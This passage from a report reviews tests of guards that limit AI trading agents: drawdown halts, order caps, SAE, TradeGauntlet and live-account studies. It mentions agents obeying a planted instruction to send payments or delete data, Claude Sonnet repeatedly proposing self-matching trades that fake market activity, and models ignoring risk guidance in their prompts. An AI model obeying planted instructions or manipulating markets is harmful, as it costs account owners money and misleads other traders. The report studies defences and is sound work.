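The paper's tests do not show how much any one of these limits helps. They replay archived decisions under different trading rules while keeping the agent's forecasts the same. With $10 stakes, trading every forecast that differed from the market price by more than five percentage points lost 9.3% over 48 trades. With the agent's own checks, the loss was 4.7% over 42 trades. But those checks removed trades for outdated data, low confidence, thin trading and excessive exposure to one event, so we can't tell how much of the difference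 came from the event cap. The 95% confidence intervals also overlap heavily, at −25% to +7% without the checks and −21% to +12% with them.

When the agent also varied its stakes, the same 42 trades returned 15.9%. The difference came from how much it bet on each trade, so it is not evidence that the risk limits worked. The stop-loss could not trigger, because the replay held every position until the event was decided or the test ended. The paper reports no separate result for the drawdown halt. Its confidence intervals are calculated as if the trades were independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if several trades depended on related events.

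*Beyond Forecasting* also cites an experiment, *Prediction Arena*, in which six AI models each traded $10,000 on a prediction market for 57 days. Each lost between 16% and 31%. The models often ignored the risk guidance in their prompts, but they could not exceed the limits set in code, including a cap of 15% of the account in any one market. This shows that code can enforce a cap. The experiment had no group without a cap, so it doesn't show whether the cap reduced losses.

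### Halting after a drawdown

A drawdown halt adds up losses from every source, including those the other limits miss. For example, if an account rose to $110,000 and then fell to $99,000, a 10% halt would block new positions.

The halt does not close positions that are already open. If that account still holds $80,000 of stock and the stock falls another 20%, the account loses another $16,000. The guard therefore also needs a limit on total exposure, so that any loss after the halt is tolerable. A stop-loss can reduce that exposure by selling, but it may get a poor price. For example, a prediction-market contract can drop from 65 cents to almost nothing on a single announcement, with no buyers at the prices in between.

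Delay makes a halt even less effective. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) compares a halt with reservations in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per order, and the company could tolerate a total of $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A price alert prompted all the agents to buy at about the same time. The table compares the losses with the company's limit.

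| Control | Average loss as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|
| Caps on each order and on each agent's order rate | 2.4 |
| Halt once losses reach the limit, reported instantly | 1.03 |
| The same halt, with reports delayed by 50 time steps | 2.2 |
| Reservation before each purchase | 0.48 |

The rush to buy lasted 50 time steps, so the delayed halt came too late to have much effect. Even with instant reports, there was a small overshoot, because a halt can react only to purchases already made. Reservations kept losses within the limit in all 300 runs, but they let through only 14% of the orders that the alert had triggered and left little room for ordinary purchases afterwards. With order caps alone, the overshoot grew with the number of agents. Ten agents stayed within the limit, but a thousand exceeded it 48 times over.

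The simulation favours reservations in one respect, because its purchases could not be undone. A trading account can often sell what it has just bought, though perhaps at a loss. Reservations and a halt also work well together, because reservations limit how much the account can have at risk and the halt stops an agent whose trades keep losing money.

The owner has to decide how trading restarts. If everything is sold when the account is worth $99,000 and new positions are blocked, the account's value hardly changes, so the drawdown stays at 10% and the halt never ends. The agent should not be able to lift the halt itself. The owner could review what went wrong and then restart trading with drawdown measured from the account's current value. The drawdown calculation also has to adjust for deposits and withdrawals. Otherwise, withdrawing $11,000 from a $110,000 account would look like a 10%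 loss, and a deposit could hide a real loss.

### Accounts and agents that the guard cannot see

A running total covers only the accounts included in it, just as a guard on Robinhood's separate agent account covers only that account. Including every account is harder when they are at different brokers, because a guard at one may have no access to the other's records. Exchange limits also miss some orders. A filing published by the SEC describes optional NYSE limits that apply to a firm's trading on that exchange, so they leave out its orders elsewhere.

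Both guards can check a shared record before they approve an order, or the limit can be divided between the brokers. If the owner already holds $12,000 of A at the first broker, the limit could be $12,000 there and $8,000 at the second. Dividing the limit works even if the two brokers' systems cannot communicate, but selling shares at one broker does not allow more buying at the other.

An owner's guard has no information about the trades other people's agents are about to place. Each agent may stay within its own mandate and still contribute to a price fall that harms all their owners. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, warns in *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026) that firms using similar models and data may trade in the same direction at once, widen the gap between buying and selling prices, and make crashes more likely.

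Most of that warning is conjecture, and the AFM describes the study as exploratory. Its main example is from April 2025, when a post on X falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. The account had just over 1,100 followers. Within minutes, the S&P 500 went from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, then fell back after the White House denied the claim. The study attributes the swing partly to trading models that read online content, but it gives no figures for their share of the trading, and people who saw the post could have traded on it too. It also says that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread. The example shows how quickly a false report can move a market, but not that AI agents caused the move or would make a future one worse.

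More direct evidence that agents react alike comes from outside trading. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed public test records in which agents working on different tasks came across the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them took the same outside action, such as sending a payment or deleting data. Retail brokers now connect many customers to the same few models, so one misleading article could plausibly prompt many similar orders. How often that happens in real markets is unknown.

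Such a rush could also make a guard's estimate of the worst loss too low. In another version of the purchasing simulation, the alert reduced the share of money that the company could recover from 75% to 25%. The system kept reserving amounts based on normal conditions, and losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs even though its own record showed no problem. Similarly, a guard might calculate the worst loss on a stock as a 10% fall before the account sells it. If thousands of agents have a stop-loss at the same level, they may all sell together and push the price down 20%.

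The AFM recommends that firms test how their models behave when others react in the same way, and that supervisors examine how models interact as well as each model separately. An owner could apply the first recommendation by assuming, when setting limits, that the account will have to sell into a falling market. Halving a position would halve the loss from any given fall in price, but it would also halve the gain from a rise.

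## How well do such guards work in tests, and what do they cost?

A guard that refuses every order stops every attack, and one that allows every order never blocks a legitimate trade. A useful test therefore has to measure protection and cost together. The published tests use six measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Harmful proposals that get through | Share of the test's attacks that end in an order the guard should have stopped |
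| False blocks | Share of legitimate proposals that the guard refuses |
| Legitimate trading lost | How much less the agent trades, or completes of its task, because of the guard |
| Maximum drawdown | The account's largest fall from an earlier high |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of steps | How bad the rare large losses are |
| Delay | Time the guard adds to each decision |

The average loss in the worst 1% of steps is called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). *Value at risk* is the loss at which the worst 1% begins, while CVaR, as Xia and colleagues explain, estimates the expected loss beyond that point. Suppose an account's ten worst losses in 1,000 steps are nine of $100 and one of $2,100. Its value at risk is $100, but its CVaR, the average of those ten losses, is $300.

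A guard that downsizes orders can have a low false-block rate and still prevent a lot of legitimate trading. If an agent proposes 100 legitimate purchases of $5,000 each, a guard that refuses five of them has a false-block rate of 5% and prevents $25,000 of trading. A guard that cuts all 100 to $1,000 has a false-block rate of zero but prevents $400,000 of trading.

### SAE on past prices

Borjigin and colleagues tested SAE, their guard with moving caps, on Binance prices for Bitcoin and Ether perpetual futures from 1 September to 1 December 2025, in 15-minute steps. The simulator charged fees, slippage and funding payments. The trading strategy was probably an ordinary program and not a language model, because its settings were things like lookback periods and thresholds. A generator mixed in attacks using orders outside the mandate, such as requests for too much leverage, floods of orders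 or trades on forbidden venues.

The researchers compared five setups. One had no guard, and another had the fixed limits of ordinary order-management software plus a stop-loss. The other three were versions of SAE. The simplest had caps that tighten depending on the state of the market and the account, the next added waiting periods, and the full design also used the trust ratings and some other checks.

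| Version | Maximum drawdown | Average loss in worst 1% of steps | Attacks that succeeded | False blocks | Delay (millionths of a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 46.4% | 0.40% | 100% | 0% | 1.3 |
| Fixed limits | 11.8% | 0.056% | 88.5% | 1.1% | 1.9 |
| Moving caps | 3.3% | 0.010% | 76.0% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Moving caps and waits | 3.6% | 0.010% | 75.9% | 0% | 3.2 |
| Full design | 3.2% | 0.010% | 72.8% | 0% | 10.3 |

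In a $100,000 account, the average loss in the worst 1% of steps would be about $400 with no guard, $56 with fixed limits and $10 with the full design. The delay was trivial in simulation, although a live guard would also need time to fetch prices and balances that the simulator already had. A guard that calls a language model is far slower. Arbiter, for example, took five to seven seconds.

Fixed limits alone achieved about four fifths of the reduction in drawdown. Moving caps achieved most of the rest, and the trust ratings, the most distinctive part of SAE, made little difference to losses. The full design let through about three percentage points fewer attacks than moving caps with waits, but the researchers tested statistical significance only between the full design and no guard, so that difference may be due to chance. Waiting periods slightly increased the drawdown, possibly because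 SAE, as specified, also drops sales during a wait.

The researchers' bound on losses leaves out forced liquidations, and they relied on the replay to cover those. But the simulator never liquidated an account, even without a guard, so the test offers no evidence on how well SAE prevents liquidation.

### Would smaller positions have done as well?

The strategy in the replay lost money with or without SAE. The 95% confidence interval for its average return per step ran from −0.0099% to −0.0050% with no guard, and from −0.0023% to −0.0017% with the full design. When a strategy loses on average, anything that makes it trade less will reduce its losses, and refusing every order would have prevented any drawdown.

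A fairer comparison would be the same strategy with every position reduced by the same fraction. Borjigin and colleagues did not run this comparison, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The full design made the average loss in the worst 1% of steps about 39 times smaller. Since no account was liquidated, gains and losses should shrink roughly in proportion to the positions. Dividing every position by 39 would therefore have matched SAE on those worst steps and kept the maximum drawdown below 2%. The average loss per step would have been about a tenth of the full design's.

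This estimate assumes that the attackers' orders shrink along with the strategy's. Without a guard, an attacker could ask for larger orders, so the estimate does not show that the guard is unnecessary. SAE also changed where the losses came from. The ratio of losses on out-of-scope orders to all the account's gains and losses fell from 0.65 with no guard to 0.12 with fixed limits and 0.02 with the full design. Scaling everything down equally would have left that ratio at 0.65. But the drop in drawdown from 46% to 3% reflects both stopping attacks and trading a losing strategy less.

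The way the researchers tuned SAE could have encouraged this. They describe an automated search for settings with a low score, which is the sum of drawdown, the average loss in the worst 1% of steps, out-of-scope losses and delay. The score does not reward profit or the amount traded. The search rejects settings with more than 20% false blocks, but cutting a legitimate order to a tiny fraction of its size does not count as a false block. The search could therefore keep improving the score by tightening the caps.

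For the same reason, SAE may have cost the strategy something even though its false-block rate was zero. Borjigin and colleagues acknowledge that the guard downsized doubtful orders more often than it refused them. Their definition of a false block allows a stricter count that includes overly constrained orders, but their results count only refusals. To judge the cost, a reader would need to know how many legitimate orders SAE reduced and by how much.

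The published average loss and maximum drawdown are also hard to reconcile. Three months contain 8,736 steps of 15 minutes. Even at the smallest average loss per step in the full design's confidence interval, the account would have lost about 14% over that time. Its maximum drawdown would then have been at least 14%, but the reported figure is 3.2%. The two figures would fit a test of no more than about 20 days. The researchers describe tuning on one part of the data and testing on another, which might explain a shorter period, but they label the results with the full three months.

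### Why most attacks still succeeded

With the full design, 72.8% of the attacks succeeded, which the paper defines as the executor receiving an order that was outside the mandate or above a cap. Borjigin and colleagues say that most of the attacks that still succeeded were timed near a change in market conditions, or were formally within the mandate but harmful in context. An order within the mandate and the caps should not count as a success under that definition, so it is unclear what the 72.8% includes.

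It is also unclear whether an attack counts as successful if SAE only shrank it. If an attacker asks for 5x leverage and gets 1x, the attacker has still made the account trade, but the possible loss is much smaller. The drop in out-of-scope losses suggests that SAE reduced the damage from each attack much more than it reduced the number of successful ones. An owner who mainly fears a ruinous loss might accept that, but one who wants no unauthorised trades would find a 72.8% success rate unacceptable.

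The attacks also did not adapt to the guard's responses, and all the prices came from a single quarter and two closely related cryptocurrencies.

### TradeGauntlet's sessions with Claude

*TradeGauntlet*, a November 2026 preprint, tests language models that can change their approach when a guard intervenes, which the strategy in SAE's replay could not do. Two Claude models traded in simulated sessions, Haiku 5.5 in 1,440 and Sonnet 5.5 in 240. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes, and once a minute the model received an update on the market, its open orders, its fills and the reasons for any refusals.

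The models had one of two legitimate tasks. One was to buy 40 lots (the simulator's unit of quantity) as cheaply as possible. The other was to act as a *market maker*, a trader who offers to buy and sell at the same time and tries to earn the difference between the two prices.

Some sessions had no guard. Others had one that checked each order separately and refused it if:

- it was more than twice the *reference depth*, the typical quantity that other traders offer at the best prices
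- it would leave the account with orders at three different prices on the same side of the market
- it would trade against one of the account's own waiting orders.

A stricter version also capped the total size of the account's waiting buy orders, and separately of its sell orders, at twice the reference depth, so splitting a large order would not get round the limit. Both versions limited the account's position and included the throttle on cancellations, but neither could downsize an order.

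The researchers paired sessions that had the same simulated market and differed in only one respect, such as whether there was a guard, so a difference within a pair can't come from one session having an easier market. Chance still affects the results, because the model makes new decisions each time and Sonnet's sessions used only 15 different market paths.

Neither model set off a conduct alert in the buying task. Sonnet bought nearly all of the 40 lots and Haiku about 60%. The total cap lowered Haiku's share by another five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 10.

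Market making did cause alerts. The table compares sessions without a guard to sessions with the total cap. *Two-sided fills*, the smaller of the amounts the model bought and sold, measure how much market making it did.

| Model and instructions | Sessions with alerts, no guard | Sessions with alerts, guard | Two-sided fills, no guard | Two-sided fills, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 lots | 18.1 lots |
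| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 lots | 18.7 lots |
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 lots | 14.0 lots |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 lots | 10.5 lots |

Every alert came from a *self-match*, in which the account trades with itself. If an agent has offered to sell at $101 and then bids $101, the exchange may match its two orders. Nobody gains or loses any shares, but the market records a trade, which can make a stock look more active than it is.

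Across both sets of instructions, the guard reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by 3.2 lots per session, or about 15%. Most of this loss had little to do with the alerts. Of the guard's 89 refusals, 63 came from the rule against a third price, 16 prevented self-matches and only 9 came from the total cap. A guard that refused only self-matches might have removed every alert with a smaller loss of fills, but the study did not include one. Downsizing would not have helped much, because an order at a forbidden price breaks the rule at any size.

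### Alerts that cannot happen

A self-match alert occurs only when an account trades against its own orders. The guard refuses any order that would do this, so there could be no such alerts while it was on, whatever the model did. The 16 refusals show that Sonnet kept proposing these orders. Anyone evaluating the agent itself should count the attempts recorded in the guard's log as well as the alerts.

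The total cap makes another alert impossible. One detector looks for a trader who displays large orders on one side of the market, trades on the other side and then cancels the displayed orders. It sounds an alert when those orders add up to at least three times the reference depth, but the cap limits them to twice that depth.

A group's total always stays below the detector's alert level, even if the depth changes between orders. When the guard accepts the last order in a group, the total is at most twice the depth at that moment, and it can only shrink afterwards as orders fill or the agent cancels them. The alert level is three times the largest depth recorded for any order in the group.

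SAE's results have a related weakness, because the same written mandate determines both which orders SAE restricts and which orders the test counts as out of scope. If the mandate omits a danger, SAE allows orders that pose it, and the test doesn't count them as out of scope.

### A one-sentence reminder

In half of the sessions, the researchers added a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct to the prompt. For Sonnet, this lowered the share of market-making sessions with alerts by 11 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 20), with no clear change in its fills. For Haiku, which already rarely traded with itself, the reminder reduced fills by 2.8 lots per session and had no detectable benefit.

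Adding a reminder to a guard may therefore help one model with little downside and have only downsides for another. The reminder can't replace the guard, because two of Sonnet's 30 sessions with the reminder still had a self-match. The study tested only one wording of the reminder, and Haiku gave more unreadable replies with it than without it. The researchers dropped the sessions with unreadable replies from the paired comparisons, which could have biased the result.

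### Costs for other legitimate traders

*TradeGauntlet* also ran simple trading programs through the same guard. A total cap of twice the reference depth hardly affected programs that bought gradually. A patient market maker traded 31% less, but its profit did not change detectably and it held a smaller inventory on average, so lost volume can overstate the harm. A cap equal to the reference depth did much more harm. One buying program completed 20 percentage points less of its order, and the larger market makers were almost unable to trade.

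An automated search for ways around the detectors found order sequences that the conduct rules missed. A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 test sessions containing these sequences, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a legitimate large market maker. Its training examples came from the same family of sequences as the test, so it would probably do worse against unfamiliar ones.

The simulated market has a single stock and no real competitors, and both models come from one company, so the percentages may not hold for a broker's customers. But the reason the alerts were impossible applies to any guard and detector that share a rule.

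### Stopping an agent or selling its position

When an account has lost too much, a guard can refuse further orders or sell the account's holdings. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compared these two responses in a simulated market with many agents.

The two researchers first measured how three language models trade a position of 300 shares. After an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company, two of the models always sold and the third sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. The researchers then simulated hundreds of agents that made the same choices at the same rates. Each agent made a decision every four minutes in a market for one stock worth $100. Other traders in that market bought whenever the price fell below $100.

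One control froze new orders for ten minutes after the price fell unusually sharply within a minute. Another, the loss limit, stopped any agent that had lost more than 3% of a full position and capped each agent's holdings at 300 shares. The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 agents that behave like the model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Control | After a fake headline | During a moderate sale by others | During a large sale by others |
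|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

When the loss limit was replaced with a stop-loss that sold each position at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and their sales triggered still more.

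In an hour with no shock, the freeze still stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and agents based on a Gemini model 2.4 times. Requiring a larger price fall before each freeze reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

These results support stopping the agents rather than selling when many of them hold the same stock, but they are weaker evidence for an owner with a single account. The simulated agents held shares without borrowing, so waiting could not lead to forced liquidation, whereas a leveraged trader might be liquidated before the price recovered. In all but one test, the stock also remained worth $100, so its price recovered. In the exception, the company's value fell by 8%, but stopping the agents still left their owners better off because it prevented sales at prices far below the new value.

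Wang and Saxena also had each agent split its sale into several smaller orders. With 200 agents, splitting the sale into four prevented the crash that otherwise followed the headline in about nine runs out of ten. With 400 or more agents, the market crashed every time, because the agents still sold everything within four minutes.

### Tests with live accounts

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test with real money. The test had no unguarded group for comparison, and DX Research Group, which ran it, had also built the system. For 21 days in February and March 2026, agents managed 3,505 accounts that customers had funded with ether. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model and traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens. Customers could set a strategy but could not choose the trades.

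Code outside the model enforced a maximum trade size, a slippage limit and a list of permitted tokens. The researchers report that 99.9% of transactions settled successfully. This figure covers only orders that passed the checks, so it measures the executor's reliability, not how well the guard screened orders. The checks also stayed the same throughout, so there is no way to tell what they prevented.

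The median account ended with about 49% of its starting value, and only 16% of accounts made a profit, according to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same agents. Each swap cost 2.3% in fees, so buying a token and selling it again lost about 4.5% before any change in price. A cap on the size of each trade does not stop fees from building up over many trades.

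The later study also covers a second group of agents, which traded perpetual futures at live prices from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money. Their 6,400 closed positions included 205 forced liquidations, which accounted for 74% of gross losses. The agents' median leverage was 5x in both the calmest and the most volatile conditions, while the liquidation rate rose from 0.7% to 4.3%.

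SAE's leverage caps address this problem by falling from 3x to 1x as volatility rises. Barton and colleagues also recommend that code scale leverage to volatility, but they leave this to future work. Results from these agents are therefore evidence that such caps are needed, but they don't measure how well the caps work.

Asking the agents to be careful did not seem to help. In 45% of decisions to open a position, the agent stated how far the price could move before liquidation but still chose the same size. Positions with such a statement were liquidated more often than the others (5.8% against 1.2%). The researchers suspect agents tended to state the distance when they were already trading aggressively.

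A rule in code that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain did better. It improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.57. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules compared made the agents profitable.

A stop-loss can help one small account and still be dangerous if thousands of accounts use the same threshold. Pretend trades cannot move real prices, whereas the simulated agents' sales pushed the price down for everyone else. This explains the apparent conflict with the finding that stop-losses can wreck a market.

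The protection also has to be in place when the price moves. During one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without the order that was supposed to close them. The researchers recommend a single operation that either opens a position with its protection or does not open it.

### Refusing compared with downsizing

None of these tests compares refusing with downsizing on the same proposed trades. SAE's replay has no version that only refuses, *TradeGauntlet*'s guard cannot downsize, and Wang and Saxena compare stopping an agent with selling its position.

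Barton and colleagues used a small neural network to try to predict which of the futures agents' orders would end in liquidation, based on the order and the information the agent had seen. The 10% of positions it rated riskiest, about 640, included 71 of the 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for simpler measures. They consider the improvement provisional.

Refusing all the flagged orders would have blocked about eight that were never liquidated for every one that was. Cutting their leverage from 5x to 2x would have kept the trades, and the price would have had to fall 50% instead of 20% to wipe out the margin. It would also have reduced the profit on the good trades, and some of the bad ones would still have lost money. To find out which response is better, a test could run both on the same orders, alongside a version that scales down every position equally, and compare their average returns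 at the same drawdown.
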